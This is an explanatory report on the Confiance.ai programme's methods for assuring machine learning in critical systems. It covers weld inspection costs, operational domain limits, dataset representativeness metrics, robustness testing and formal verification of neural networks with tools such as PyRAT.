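# Confiance.ai research on robustness, explainability, uncertainty and data quality

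## The research programme and its weld inspection test case

Confiance.ai was a French research programme on how to use machine learning in critical systems, whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. It began in January 2021 with a budget of 45 million euros, 30 million of it public, according to the launch announcement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021). The thirteen founding partners were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research bodies (CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX). IRT SystemX, a technological research institute, ran the programme. It ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. By then some fifty organisations had taken part. The programme's former president, Mangeant (2025), counted 13 industrial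 use cases, more than 50 software components, more than 130 guides and 85 scientific publications in *Stratégies d’industrialisation de l’IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques*.

### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

Engineers who assure conventional software start by specifying what the system must do. They break that specification into more and more detailed requirements, write code for each one, and then test from the most detailed requirements back up to the broadest, tracing every test to the requirement it checks. This process is called the "V-model" because the steps down and back up form a V when drawn as a diagram.

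A machine learning component, the part of a system whose behaviour comes from data, breaks this chain near the top. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a bad weld looks like, so developers collect photographs labelled with the right answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers mostly match the labels.

The consequences were a starting point for the programme. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, a paper from the programme's first year, that in many applications the environment is too complex to reduce to a clear set of possible inputs. Examples replace an explicit rule from input to output, so the training data have to serve as detailed requirements. A photograph with the wrong label becomes a faulty requirement, and a test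 photograph with the same fault will not expose it. More testing does not easily solve this, because so many factors can influence a model that a valid demonstration might, in the worst case, take millions of test samples. Mattioli and colleagues saw promise in mathematical proof and simulation but judged both to be at an early stage. In practice, engineers usually narrow the problem by fixing an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the component is meant to work, and then showing that the training and test data cover it.

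How badly the ordinary methods fail depends on the stakes. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) takes up the safety engineer Philip Koopman's view that the V-model cannot hold for machine learning at all, because it depends on rigorous checks at every step and a learned component offers only probabilities. In aviation, however, conventional assurance processes have worked for learned components in a few uses, such as classifying runway signs, up to the third most demanding of five assurance levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that above that level the standard methods are insufficient and AI needs its own assurance frameworks.

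### How the programme divided the work

The programme's structure followed the life of a component: managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022), a workshop paper in the CEUR proceedings, describes this plan and a further strand on engineering and certification method that ran across all four stages.

*Methods and tools for trusted AI* (Mattioli and Gelin, 2021) presents the programme's seven projects with samples of their expected output. The data and knowledge engineering project was to build trustworthy datasets and find ways to characterise them. The trust by design project looked for ways to train and structure components so that they have the wanted properties from the start. Characterisation and verification dealt with finished components, including "black box" products whose inner workings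 the buyer cannot see. The embedded AI project worked on compressing networks and generating code for small on-board hardware. The other three projects spanned these four. One covered process and vocabulary, one covered certification (risk analysis, and structured arguments linking evidence to a safety claim), and one combined the tools and tried them on industrial cases.

Braunschweig and his co-authors also sorted more than 40 detailed scientific challenges into three groups:

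- **Trustworthy system engineering with AI components.** How to build a component with controlled trust, how to qualify it and the system around it, and how to keep its properties when memory, computing power and energy are scarce.
- **Trust and learning data.** How to qualify data and knowledge for learning, and how to build them so that they increase confidence in what the component learns.
- **Trust and human interaction.** What users need from the system, and what designers and certifiers need, which may be something else.

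One challenge from the first group is that a component should detect when it is leaving its ODD. This requires defining the ODD as formally as possible, raising an alert as the system nears the boundary, and having a mechanism to stop the system once it is outside. Braunschweig and colleagues concede that "trustworthy", at least in the early phases, could be read as "safe".

The programme planned to begin with neural networks in applications of low criticality, with a human still in the loop, and to reach highly critical ones by 2024. *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (Morvan, 2024), the programme's closing white paper, states that generative AI was not a subject of the programme, but that some results carry over to it. Air Liquide did use generative AI as a tool, to help its bottle-counting models work at night and in rain and snow (IRT SystemX,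 *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods*, 2024).

### Renault's welds

One of the first use cases came from Renault. Cameras on the production line photograph weld seams on the vehicle's chassis, and a detector judges from each picture whether the weld is sound. Renault built the detector with neural networks because people who are not software experts can manage the training. It classified the welds very well, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it, so the programme set out to assemble arguments that might persuade them. According to IRT SystemX, the managers were most reluctant about critical welds, and the case became the first end-to-end evaluation of the programme's method. IRT SystemX did not report whether the managers accepted the detector.

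A public version of the data was released for a competition in 2025. According to the competition's announcement, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, it has 22,851 images of three seams, and only 500 of them show a defect. A component may answer OK (no defect), KO (defect) or UNKNOWN, which is for doubtful cases and for images outside the ODD, such as very dark ones. A later and larger release, European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, has about 114,000 images of 12 seam types, 1.4% of them defective. In the intended use, an operator reviews every weld marked KO or UNKNOWN but not those marked OK, so a defective weld marked OK is the one error that no one downstream is in a position to catch.

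Accuracy barely reflects that error. A component that answers OK to every image would be right on 22,351 of the 22,851 images, an accuracy of 97.8%, while missing all 500 defects.

The competition's organisers therefore gave each combination of truth and answer its own cost, which they published in the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*:

| | Answer KO | Answer OK | Answer UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
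| **Weld is defective** | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| **Weld is sound** | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

A missed defect costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm. This can turn a ranking upside down. Imagine two components, A and B, run on the whole dataset, and leave aside the extra weights that the organisers attach to particular seams:

| | Missed defects | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
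| Always OK | 500 | 0 | 97.8% | 1,508,940 |
| Component A | 100 | 0 | 99.6% | 319,500 |
| Component B | 10 | 1,000 | 95.6% | 81,476 |

B makes ten times as many errors as A and is less accurate than the component that doesn't use the image, but it costs about a quarter as much as A. It would still spare the operator most of the work, since it sends 1,490 images, or 6.5% of the total, for review.

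The matrix also determines when a component should answer UNKNOWN. Let *p* be the probability that a given weld is defective. Answering OK costs 3,000*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average, and answering UNKNOWN costs 41*p* + 20(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* ≈ 0.0066, so OK has the lowest average cost only when the probability that the weld is sound is above 99.3%. KO costs least once *p* passes about 0.41, and UNKNOWN costs least between the two thresholds. About 2.2% of the welds in the dataset are defective, which is above the first threshold, so a component with no other information should answer UNKNOWN every time. The total cost would be 467,520, less than a third of the cost of always answering OK. These results assume that the component's probabilities are well calibrated, and achieving that is itself a research problem.

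### From attributes to one score

Besides the detector's cost on ordinary images, a quality manager wants to know whether it still works when the picture is a little blurred and whether its reasons can be inspected. The programme called such properties trust attributes, meaning measurable properties that count towards trustworthiness. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, a review from the programme by Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, lists six broad ones: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. It adds a condition that many prototypes do not meet: engineers can assess the attributes only if the ODD is clearly defined.

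Strictly speaking, nobody can measure trustworthiness itself, because there is no reference quantity to compare it with, as a metre rule is for length. What engineers can do is put each attribute on a scale. The programme's procedure for this comes from Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, and has four steps. The engineers first arrange the attributes in a tree, with general ones branching into specific ones. Each end point gets a metric; for robustness to blur it might be how well the classification holds up as blur increases. A utility function *u* then converts each metric to a common scale from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (fully satisfied), according to what the stakeholders care about. Finally, an aggregation function *F* combines the results:

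*u*(*x*) = *F*(*u*₁(*x*₁), …, *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

*F* only has to give 0 when every attribute is at 0, give 1 when every attribute is at 1, and never decrease when an attribute improves.

Many functions qualify, and the choice determines whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. The most common choice, the weighted sum, allows this. It also assumes that the criteria are independent, which the 2023 paper calls a major limitation because criteria often interact. The paper points to the older Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every group of attributes as well as to each attribute alone.

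Suppose, as an invented example, that a component scores 0.9 on performance and 0.3 on robustness, and that the stakeholders value either property alone at 0.3 but the two together at 1. Both scores reach 0.3, which contributes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Performance exceeds that level by 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 because performance alone is valued at 0.3. The total is 0.48, lower than the plain average of 0.6 because the scores are unbalanced. Aggregation was still work in progress in 2023.

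### The 2025 welding challenge

The competition on Renault's data used the scheme after the programme had closed, under the European Trustworthy AI Association, which inherited the programme's results. The association is a non-profit founded in Brussels in September 2025 after an incubation phase led by six of the programme's partners. It maintains and extends the method and the tools as open source, trains and supports engineering teams, contributes to standards and runs open challenges on industrial data.

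The welding challenge was open to anyone, with a first prize of 4,000 euros. The organisers scored each entry on six attributes and took a weighted mean:

| Attribute | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Error costs, ordinary classification quality and speed | 0.30 |
| Robustness | Stability under blur, changed light, rotation and shift | 0.25 |
| Monitoring | Detection of images outside the ODD | 0.20 |
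| Uncertainty | Whether stated probabilities are honest and useful | 0.15 |
| Generalisation | Results on weld types absent from training | 0.05 |
| Drift | Behaviour as image conditions slowly worsen | 0.05 |

Before taking the mean, the organisers rescaled each attribute so that a poor entry scores near 10 out of 100 and a good one near 90. They also checked the ranking against artificial entries. An entry that always answers "UNKNOWN" scores about 10, and one that always answers "OK" scores very low, even though it can achieve high plain accuracy.

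The organisers chose a weighted mean, whose limits the programme's own researchers had pointed out two years earlier. The formula sets no minimum for any attribute, so strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. A component with no robustness and perfect marks elsewhere would score 75. Losing 20 points on robustness lowers the overall score by 5 points, and gaining about 17 points on performance would offset that. Even within performance, error costs have a weight of 0.4, against 0.6 for an ordinary classification score. According to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Terms & Conditions*, the ranking rested on the overall score alone. That is reasonable for awarding a prize but seems too forgiving for a decision about a production line, where a minimum for each attribute would be the obvious fix.

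The formula does not include explainability, although the first announcement had listed it among the criteria. The operator wants to see where in the picture the defect lies, but an entry could win without showing this.

The only published result appears to be one sentence in the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), which reports that the aggregate score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. The association gives neither the winners' names nor a breakdown by attribute. The organisers had calibrated the scale so that a "good" entry, with 2.5% to 5% classification errors and 5% errors in spotting images outside the ODD, scores about 90, slightly above the best result. But a component that scored zero on uncertainty and full marks on everything else would also get 85. Without the breakdown, readers cannot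 tell how many defective welds the best entry let through.

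## Data quality and the limits of intended use

An ODD is only useful if an engineer can compare a photograph or a whole dataset with it and get a clear answer. It therefore has to consist of measurable variables, each with a range, rather than phrases such as "normal factory lighting".

### Writing the limits down

Mattioli and colleagues describe how to get from an ODD to a dataset. Engineers pick out the operating conditions in the system's requirements that could change the input. Each condition becomes an attribute that describes every sample, such as the lighting in a photograph. These attributes form the core of a dataset specification, which sets out what to collect, which items are mandatory and how to verify them. Once the component is in service, a monitor can measure the same attributes on each new image.

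The ODD for Renault's welds has four variables. The limits below come from the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, and the two images are invented.

| Variable | Limit | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60 to 140 "lumens" | 95 | 42 |
| Rotation of the seam | −10° to 10° | 4° | 4° |
| Shift of the part | 5 mm, or about 100 pixels | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| Blur | "variable" | slight | slight |

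Image A is within every limit, so the component classifies the weld, although it may still answer UNKNOWN if the picture is ambiguous. Image B fails only on brightness, but a single failure means the component must answer UNKNOWN. This applies however confident the network is, because confidence is a poor guide here. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies from outside the programme and reports evidence that neural classifiers can remain confident on inputs unlike anything they learned from.

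An image can also pass all four checks and still be abnormal, for instance because of a fingerprint on the lens. Catching that takes a different kind of detector, such as one that uses the network's internal signals.

### Limits that nobody can check

The brightness limit is given in lumens, which is the wrong unit for a photograph. Lumens measure the total light a lamp gives out, whereas a digital photograph consists of pixel values, usually between 0 and 255. Those values depend on the exposure time, the lens and the camera settings as well as on the lamps. The organisers may have meant an average pixel value, which would fit a range of 60 to 140, but the announcement does not define it that way. A team that took the unit literally would measure the lamps and miss a dirty lens that darkens every picture. Two suppliers could also build monitors that give different results for the same image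 while both claiming to follow the specification.

The operational design domain (ODD) sets no limit on blur. Read strictly, it includes even images in which the seam is too blurred to recognise, so the component must give an answer and nothing in the ODD calls for the monitor to intervene. Without a limit, test engineers also don't know how much blur to test.

The other two limits are numerical but leave some questions open. A part that moves 4 mm sideways and 4 mm down is inside the ODD if the limit applies to each direction separately, but outside it if the limit applies to the total distance, which is about 5.7 mm. The conversion from 5 mm to 100 pixels depends on the seam and the camera position, so knocking the camera changes the limit in pixels. Software also has to find the seam before it can measure the rotation. If that measurement can be wrong by 2°, a reading of 9° might mean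 a true angle of 11°, so to be safe, a monitor would accept only readings up to 8°.

Measuring everything from the image would solve part of this. DQM-ML's *Metrics Guide*, which documents the current version of the programme's data quality library, lists brightness, contrast and sharpness among the properties the software extracts from each picture. One of its methods is Laplacian variance, a common measure of sharpness that is high when brightness changes abruptly between neighbouring pixels and lower when the image is blurred. A minimum value would replace "variable" with a limit that a monitor can enforce, but a very smooth weld also has few abrupt changes, so each type of seam would probably need its own minimum.

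*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* applies the same translation to an aviation system that detects runways in camera images. It converts constraints on the landing system into image properties, and then into data requirements that engineers can verify.

### Whether the data fill the ODD

Once the limits are measurable, engineers can assess data coverage, which is how much of the ODD the dataset represents. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025), a University of Warwick paper, distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions the system is expected to meet in practice. Both are sensible targets for a dataset, and a critical system needs test sets for both. Suppose nine in ten welds have a brightness close to 100. A test set that copies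 the factory gives a fair estimate of the everyday error rate but contains few dark images. A test set spread evenly from 60 to 140 tests the dark end properly, but its average error rate will differ from the factory's.

DQM (Data Quality Metrics) is the programme's own open-source library for measuring data quality, developed by IRT SystemX with Atos and CEA. Some of its metrics use only the data, and the rest also use a machine learning model. In *DQM*, Chaouche, Randon and colleagues (2024) report its use on industrial datasets, including some for autonomous driving.

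The documentation, IRT SystemX's *Welcome to dqm-ml's documentation*, defines representativeness as how well the distribution of key characteristics conforms to a specification. The basic check is a chi-square test, which sorts the images into bins and compares the observed count *O* in each bin with the expected count *E*:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

A dataset of 100 images might have 40, 30, 20 and 10 images in four lighting bins, where an even spread would put 25 in each. The differences are 15, 5, −5 and −15, and their squares add up to 500. Dividing by 25 gives a statistic of 20. If the images came from an even distribution, the statistic would exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time, so the dataset fails the test for an even spread.

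The library also has a measure of the programme's own, called GRTE, which uses entropy. Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, is highest when the images are spread evenly over the bins and zero when they are all in one. The formula, as implemented by Adjed and Djato, in *Source code for dqm.representativeness.metric*, is

GRTE = exp(−2 |*H*(expected) − *H*(observed)|)

A score of 1 means that the two entropies are equal. For diversity, meaning the presence of everything that the specification requires, one option is the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ *p*². It is the probability that two images drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. The three measures can give quite different impressions of the same data:

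| Images per lighting bin | Chi-square statistic | GRTE | Gini-Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 34, 33, 33, 0 | 33.4 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The last dataset has no images from a quarter of the lighting range. The source code of DQM-ML (2026), the library's second version, would still label it "high representativeness", because by default it applies that label to any GRTE above 0.5. The Gini-Simpson index also barely changes, because it counts only the categories that are present. GRTE can also miss a mismatch when the target is uneven. If the specification calls for 10, 40, 40 and 10 images and the dataset has 40, 10, 10 and 40, the entropies are identical and the formula gives a perfect score.

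### How a good score can mislead

The chi-square test is stricter than GRTE, but its result depends heavily on the number of images. According to the documentation of SDV, an unrelated toolkit for synthetic data, the test is invalid when counts are too small, and with enough data it will nearly always find a difference. For example, a split of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% is nearly even, and with 100 images the statistic is 0.08. With all 22,851 images from the welding challenge, the same split gives about 18 and fails. A set of 20 images split 8, 6, 4 and 2 is much less even, but its statistic is only 4, so it passes.

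Some problems come from the way the library sets up the comparison:

- **Missing limits.** If the user does not enter the ODD's limits, the code takes the lowest and highest values in the dataset instead. Images spread evenly between 95 and 105 would look fully representative while covering an eighth of the range from 60 to 140.
- **Images outside the ODD.** The outermost bins extend to infinity, according to Adjed and Djato, in *dqm.representativeness package*. A nearly black image therefore counts towards the darkest bin and can hide a shortage of valid dark images.
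- **Random expectations.** The second version does not use exactly 25 as the expected count. It draws random values from the target distribution and counts those. This roughly doubles the statistic for good data, so with four bins a dataset from exactly the right distribution would fail about 27% of the time instead of 5%. With the default ten bins it would fail about half the time.

The original code also has an error in its Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, an alternative that needs no bins. Given limits of 60 and 140, the test compares the data with a uniform distribution from 60 to 260. The second version corrects this.

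Even if the test had no flaws, it would examine only one variable at a time. Suppose engineers divide brightness and rotation into four bins each, which makes 16 combinations. A dataset could fill every bin evenly and pass the test for each variable, yet contain only four of the combinations. Covering all 16 is hard when defects are rare. If the challenge's 500 defects were spread evenly, each combination would have about ten per seam.

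A chi-square test on brightness also cannot detect a wrong label, because a defective weld marked OK falls into the same lighting bin as one labelled correctly. It likewise cannot detect a gap in a variable that nobody recorded, such as oil on the metal. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that problems at the source can become part of the baseline that a model learns from, and are then hard to detect at run time. Only three of their 27 studies dealt with label quality, and five with representativeness.

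### Comparing datasets through a network

IRT SystemX's *A driving force for responsible AI to transform the industry of tomorrow* gives "data-model coverage" as its example of a metric that depends on the model, but the library's documentation lists only one such metric, the domain gap. This is the difference between two sets of images, such as those from an existing production line and those from a new one.

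The software passes both sets through a neural network and takes the numbers, called features, that one of its layers produces for each image. It then measures how far apart the two groups of features are. The simplest version of one metric, maximum mean discrepancy, is the squared distance between the two average feature lists:

MMD² = ‖mean(source) − mean(target)‖²

Another metric, the proxy A-distance, trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and computes 2(1 − 2 × error). A classifier that is always right gives 2, and one that does no better than guessing should give 0. *Source code for dqm.domain_gap.metrics*, by Randon, Chaouche and Adjed, lets the user choose between absolute and squared error. With squared error, a classifier that gives every image a 50% probability scores 1 instead of 0, so results can be compared only if they use the same setting.

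The domain gap needs no labels, so a factory can compute it before anyone has inspected the new images. A large gap is a good reason to test again before relying on the detector. A small gap is weaker evidence that the detector is still reliable, because it depends on the network and layer used to compute it. A network that responds little to fine cracks will give a small gap even if the new line produces many more of them.

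### Labelling and exploring the data

Pixano and DebiAI help people find and correct problems in the data. Pixano comes from CEA List, a partner laboratory, and the programme used it as a ready-made tool. It produces annotations for images or video, with pre-trained models to speed up the work, according to IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems*. DebiAI, which IRT SystemX developed in the programme, uses a dataset and the results of one or more models to produce charts and comparisons that show biases and weak subsets. If a weld detector missed most of the defects in dark pictures of one seam, DebiAI could identify that group of pictures, and an annotator could check their labels in Pixano.

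TADkit, also from the programme, detects anomalies in time series, such as readings from a machine's sensors. It lets users compare and combine more than ten detection methods. The partners applied it to cases from Air Liquide and Naval Group, but IRT SystemX rates it at technology readiness level 3 out of 9 (proof of concept).

Most of the time spent labelling weld images goes on sound welds. A random sample of 1,000 images from the challenge data would contain about 22 defects. Active learning is meant to reduce this work by choosing which images to label next. A model trained on a small labelled set scores the unlabelled images, people label those with the least certain predictions, and the cycle repeats. CEA and Valeo researchers spoke about the method at a workshop in February 2021, but *An engineering platform for trustworthy AI* (2021) gives only the title of their talk, not how much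 labelling the method saved. The chosen images are harder than usual and therefore unrepresentative, so engineers need a separate random sample to estimate the error rate in the factory.

### Adding what experts know

Knowledge engineering means putting what experts know into a form that a system can use. The weld case makes modest use of it. Some seams matter more to safety than others because of their position on the vehicle, which a photograph of the seam doesn't show. Experts supply this information as a criticality level, which increases the penalty for missing a defect on that seam. The network still learns what a defect looks like from images, and the experts' knowledge affects how cautious the component should be.

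The programme's 2021 roadmap extended beyond data-driven AI to knowledge-based AI, and then to hybrid systems. IRT SystemX's later strategy still lists hybrids of AI with physical or human knowledge among the challenges for new projects, which suggests that much of this work remained to be done.

### Cleaning images at Air Liquide

Air Liquide, the industrial gas company, uses cameras to count bottles stored outdoors. Its counting model, trained mostly on sunny daytime pictures, did noticeably worse at night and in bad weather. Collecting and labelling enough pictures of every condition would have been slow. Within the programme, IRT SystemX instead developed NeuralDE (Neural Domain Extension), an open-source library that cleans each image before the model receives it, for example by removing raindrops or snowflakes.

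IRT SystemX reports that NeuralDE halved the counting error at night and brought accuracy above 98%. Air Liquide put it into its production pipeline, and it is one of the programme's clearer industrial successes. However, the institute credits both the cleaning and better handling of new conditions, and gives no separate figures for rain and snow, so it is uncertain how much the cleaning alone contributed.

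Cleaning images can introduce errors that the overall accuracy may not reveal. A picture doesn't show what is behind a raindrop, so the software fills the gap with something plausible based on other pictures. It might remove a real bottle or add one that isn't there. In an inventory, this would make the count wrong, but someone can correct it later.

The same mistake could be dangerous in weld inspection. A small dark spot might be dirt on the lens or a hole in the metal, and software that has learned to remove spots could remove the hole. The weld would then look sound, the detector would classify it as OK, and no operator would look at it. Cleaning can also defeat the ODD check. If the monitor measures brightness after the software has lightened the image, a picture that was far too dark passes, so the monitor should measure the original image. Before extending the ODD to darker pictures,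 engineers should darken photographs of known defects, clean the images and count how many defects the detector still finds.

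## Robustness tests, formal proofs and embedded hardware

The programme's first method for testing the robustness of Renault's weld detector was also to alter photographs in a controlled way and count the new errors. Braunschweig and colleagues describe how, in 2021, the programme's researchers simulated camera and lighting faults by blurring weld pictures, making them brighter or darker, and adding dead pixels or whole dead columns. They then increased the severity of each fault step by step and plotted how the classification error grew.

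These curves show at what point a detector starts to fail. Whether that point matters depends on which faults occur in the factory, how strong they get and how much loss of accuracy the quality requirement allows. Braunschweig and colleagues note that only the owner of the use case can determine this.

### Testing without the right answer

When engineers blur a weld picture to test a detector, the picture keeps its original label, so they can still check whether the detector got it right. In many other tests, nobody knows the right answer. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) call this the oracle problem in *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* and describe metamorphic testing as a partial solution. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should.

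CEA developed the robustness-testing tool AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software) in the programme. According to CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, the researchers first used it on Renault's rear-axle welds. They generated images with varying focus and exposure, checked whether several models stayed accurate within preset limits, and ranked the models by stability. Renault planned to add AIMOS to its quality control process.

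The second case, from Airbus, was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. It uses another aircraft's position, heading and speed to select one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original design looks up the advisory in a very large table, and researchers have trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Mirroring an encounter should also mirror the advisory, so "weak left" should become "weak right". AIMOS found that 42 of the networks were more than 95% stable under this change, while the other three were only 60% to 70% stable.

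*CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) breaks the results down by the previous advisory, which determines which network the system uses. Agreement averaged 89.7% after "clear of conflict" and at least 95.3% after each of the other four. This suggests that most of the weak networks are in the "clear of conflict" group, so developers know to look there.

Passing a symmetry test is weak evidence that a network is correct, although failing one is good evidence of a fault. Stability is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. For example, a network that turned towards the other aircraft in both versions of an encounter would pass the symmetry test, and a weld detector that answered OK to every image would pass a blur test, because blur would never change its answer.

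### What tests leave open

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each can go up or down by one brightness step or stay the same, the number of possible images has more than 70,000 digits, and no human could tell most of these images apart.

If engineers test 1,000 random variants of an image and the detector's answer never changes, they can be 95% confident that it changes for fewer than about 0.3% of all the variants. That may be good enough for random camera noise, but it still allows a vast number of failures, some of which can be found deliberately. In an adversarial attack, someone calculates a small change that alters the network's answer. In a well-known example, a little added noise made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* makes the same point for aviation, that no finite test set can certify that a component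 is correct across a large input space.

### Proving that small changes don't matter

Formal verification deals with all the variants at once. The usual property is local robustness. Let *N*(*x*) be the list of scores that a network gives to the possible classes for an image *x*, and let its decision be the class with the highest score. The network is locally robust at an image *x*₀, for a change of size ε, if

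argmax *N*(*x*′) = argmax *N*(*x*₀) for every *x*′ with max |*x*′ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ ε

In words, the decision stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε. The decision doesn't have to be right, so a network can meet this definition while misclassifying a defective weld. The definition also leaves out some changes that look minor to a person. For example, moving a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a dark pixel at the edge of a seam bright, a much larger change than a small ε allows.

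PyRAT is CEA's tool for proving such properties. CEA began developing it in 2019, before the programme, and used it on some of the programme's industrial cases. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) explains its method, abstract interpretation. PyRAT runs a set containing every allowed image through the network, instead of a single image. At each layer it calculates a set that is certain to contain all the possible results, and usually some impossible ones. If every point in the final set satisfies the property, the property is proved.

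The simplest sets are intervals. Many networks use the function ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. For example, the aim might be to prove that the tiny network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) never outputs more than 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1.

| | *x* in [−1, 1] | *x* in [−1, 0] | *x* in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(*x*) | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(−*x*) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
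| *y* | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The two terms can't both reach 1 at once, because *x* and −*x* are never both positive. The calculation in the first column allows this combination, so its upper limit is 2 and the proof fails. Splitting the range of *x* at zero removes the impossible combination. Each half then gives [0, 1], the true output range, so interval calculations prove the property only after the split.

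Zonotopes avoid some of this loss by tracking what the terms have in common. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of "noise symbols", which range from −1 to 1. PyRAT replaces ReLU(*x*) on this range with the band 0.5*x* + 0.25 ± 0.25, and ReLU(−*x*) with −0.5*x* + 0.25 ± 0.25. When it adds the two, the *x* terms cancel and leave 0.5 ± 0.5, which is again [0, 1]. Here zonotopes prove the property without any split. The bands are still approximate, because the first lets ReLU(*x*) go down to −0.5, although a ReLU is never negative. Such errors build up over many layers. "Constrained" zonotopes reduce them by adding rules, such as requiring the output to be non-negative.

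When the result is still too loose, PyRAT splits the problem by dividing the range of an input, as in the example, or by treating a ReLU's positive and negative cases separately. Given unlimited time, splitting on ReLUs always gives a definite answer for a network that uses only ReLUs, but 30 undecided ReLUs can produce about a billion combinations.

### How far the proofs reach

Lemesle and colleagues tested PyRAT on 186 ACAS Xu properties and on 100 local robustness properties for CIFAR-100, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 100 classes. A typical ACAS Xu property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A property is "falsified" when PyRAT finds an input that breaks it.

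| Problem and method | Proved | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, zonotopes | 4 | 13 | 169 |
| ACAS Xu, constrained zonotopes | 42 | 13 | 131 |
| ACAS Xu, constrained, splitting inputs | **138** | **47** | **1** |
| ACAS Xu, constrained, splitting ReLUs | 83 | 42 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, zonotopes | 0 | 12 | 88 |
| CIFAR-100, constrained zonotopes | 8 | 12 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100, constrained, splitting inputs | 8 | 12 | 80 |
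| CIFAR-100, constrained, splitting ReLUs | **32** | **12** | **56** |

Splitting inputs works very well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, and the best run took about 49 minutes for all 186 properties. It proved nothing extra on the photographs, because they have 3,072 inputs each and halving the range of one pixel value hardly narrows the result. Splitting on ReLUs helped more, but over half of the properties for the photographs remained undecided after 100 seconds each.

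Developers can also make networks easier to verify by calculating these sets during training and penalising the network when the sets are too wide. The programme tried this on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The resulting models were 95% accurate, and PyRAT proved them locally robust on more than 90% of the test images. This is the programme's strongest verification result, but it is hard to judge because Lemesle and colleagues describe the perturbation only as "small".

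The size of the change matters a great deal. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on the annual competition for neural network verifiers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for networks trained to be robust on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes. At two brightness steps out of 255, one network classified 84% of images correctly, and a verifier proved 66% to be both correct and robust. A network of the same design trained for eight steps reached only 57% and 35%, so training for larger changes made the network much worse at ordinary classification.

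PyRAT came third of 13 tools in the 2026 competition. It solved 2,679 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (79%) by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%. PyRAT returned no incorrect results, whereas the fourth-placed tool returned 94 that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. In critical systems, where a false proof is worse than no proof, this matters more than solving a few extra problems.

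A score of 94% doesn't mean that verification is nearly ready for a weld inspection line, because the competition's problems have to be solvable in minutes, so many involve small networks or tiny changes. One benchmark covers camera movement, which is similar to what happens in a factory, but its examples include a shift of 0.01 mm. Renault's ODD allows the part to move 5 mm, 500 times as far. For changes of that size, engineers still depend mainly on tests.

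### Stating what to prove

Verifiers differ in the problems they handle well, so engineers may want to try several. CAISAR, an open-source platform from CEA, lets them write a property once in the specification language WhyML, then translates it for the chosen tool. The 2022 version could already call PyRAT and AIMOS, and *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) reports support for nine verification tools.

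The language can also express properties that the competition's original format could not. One example requires two networks' outputs to differ by no more than 0.125 for every possible input, which an engineer could use to compare a network with its compressed version. Another covers a chain in which the first network's output becomes the second one's input. The competition's new format, released in 2026, also allows several networks, so this advantage is now smaller.

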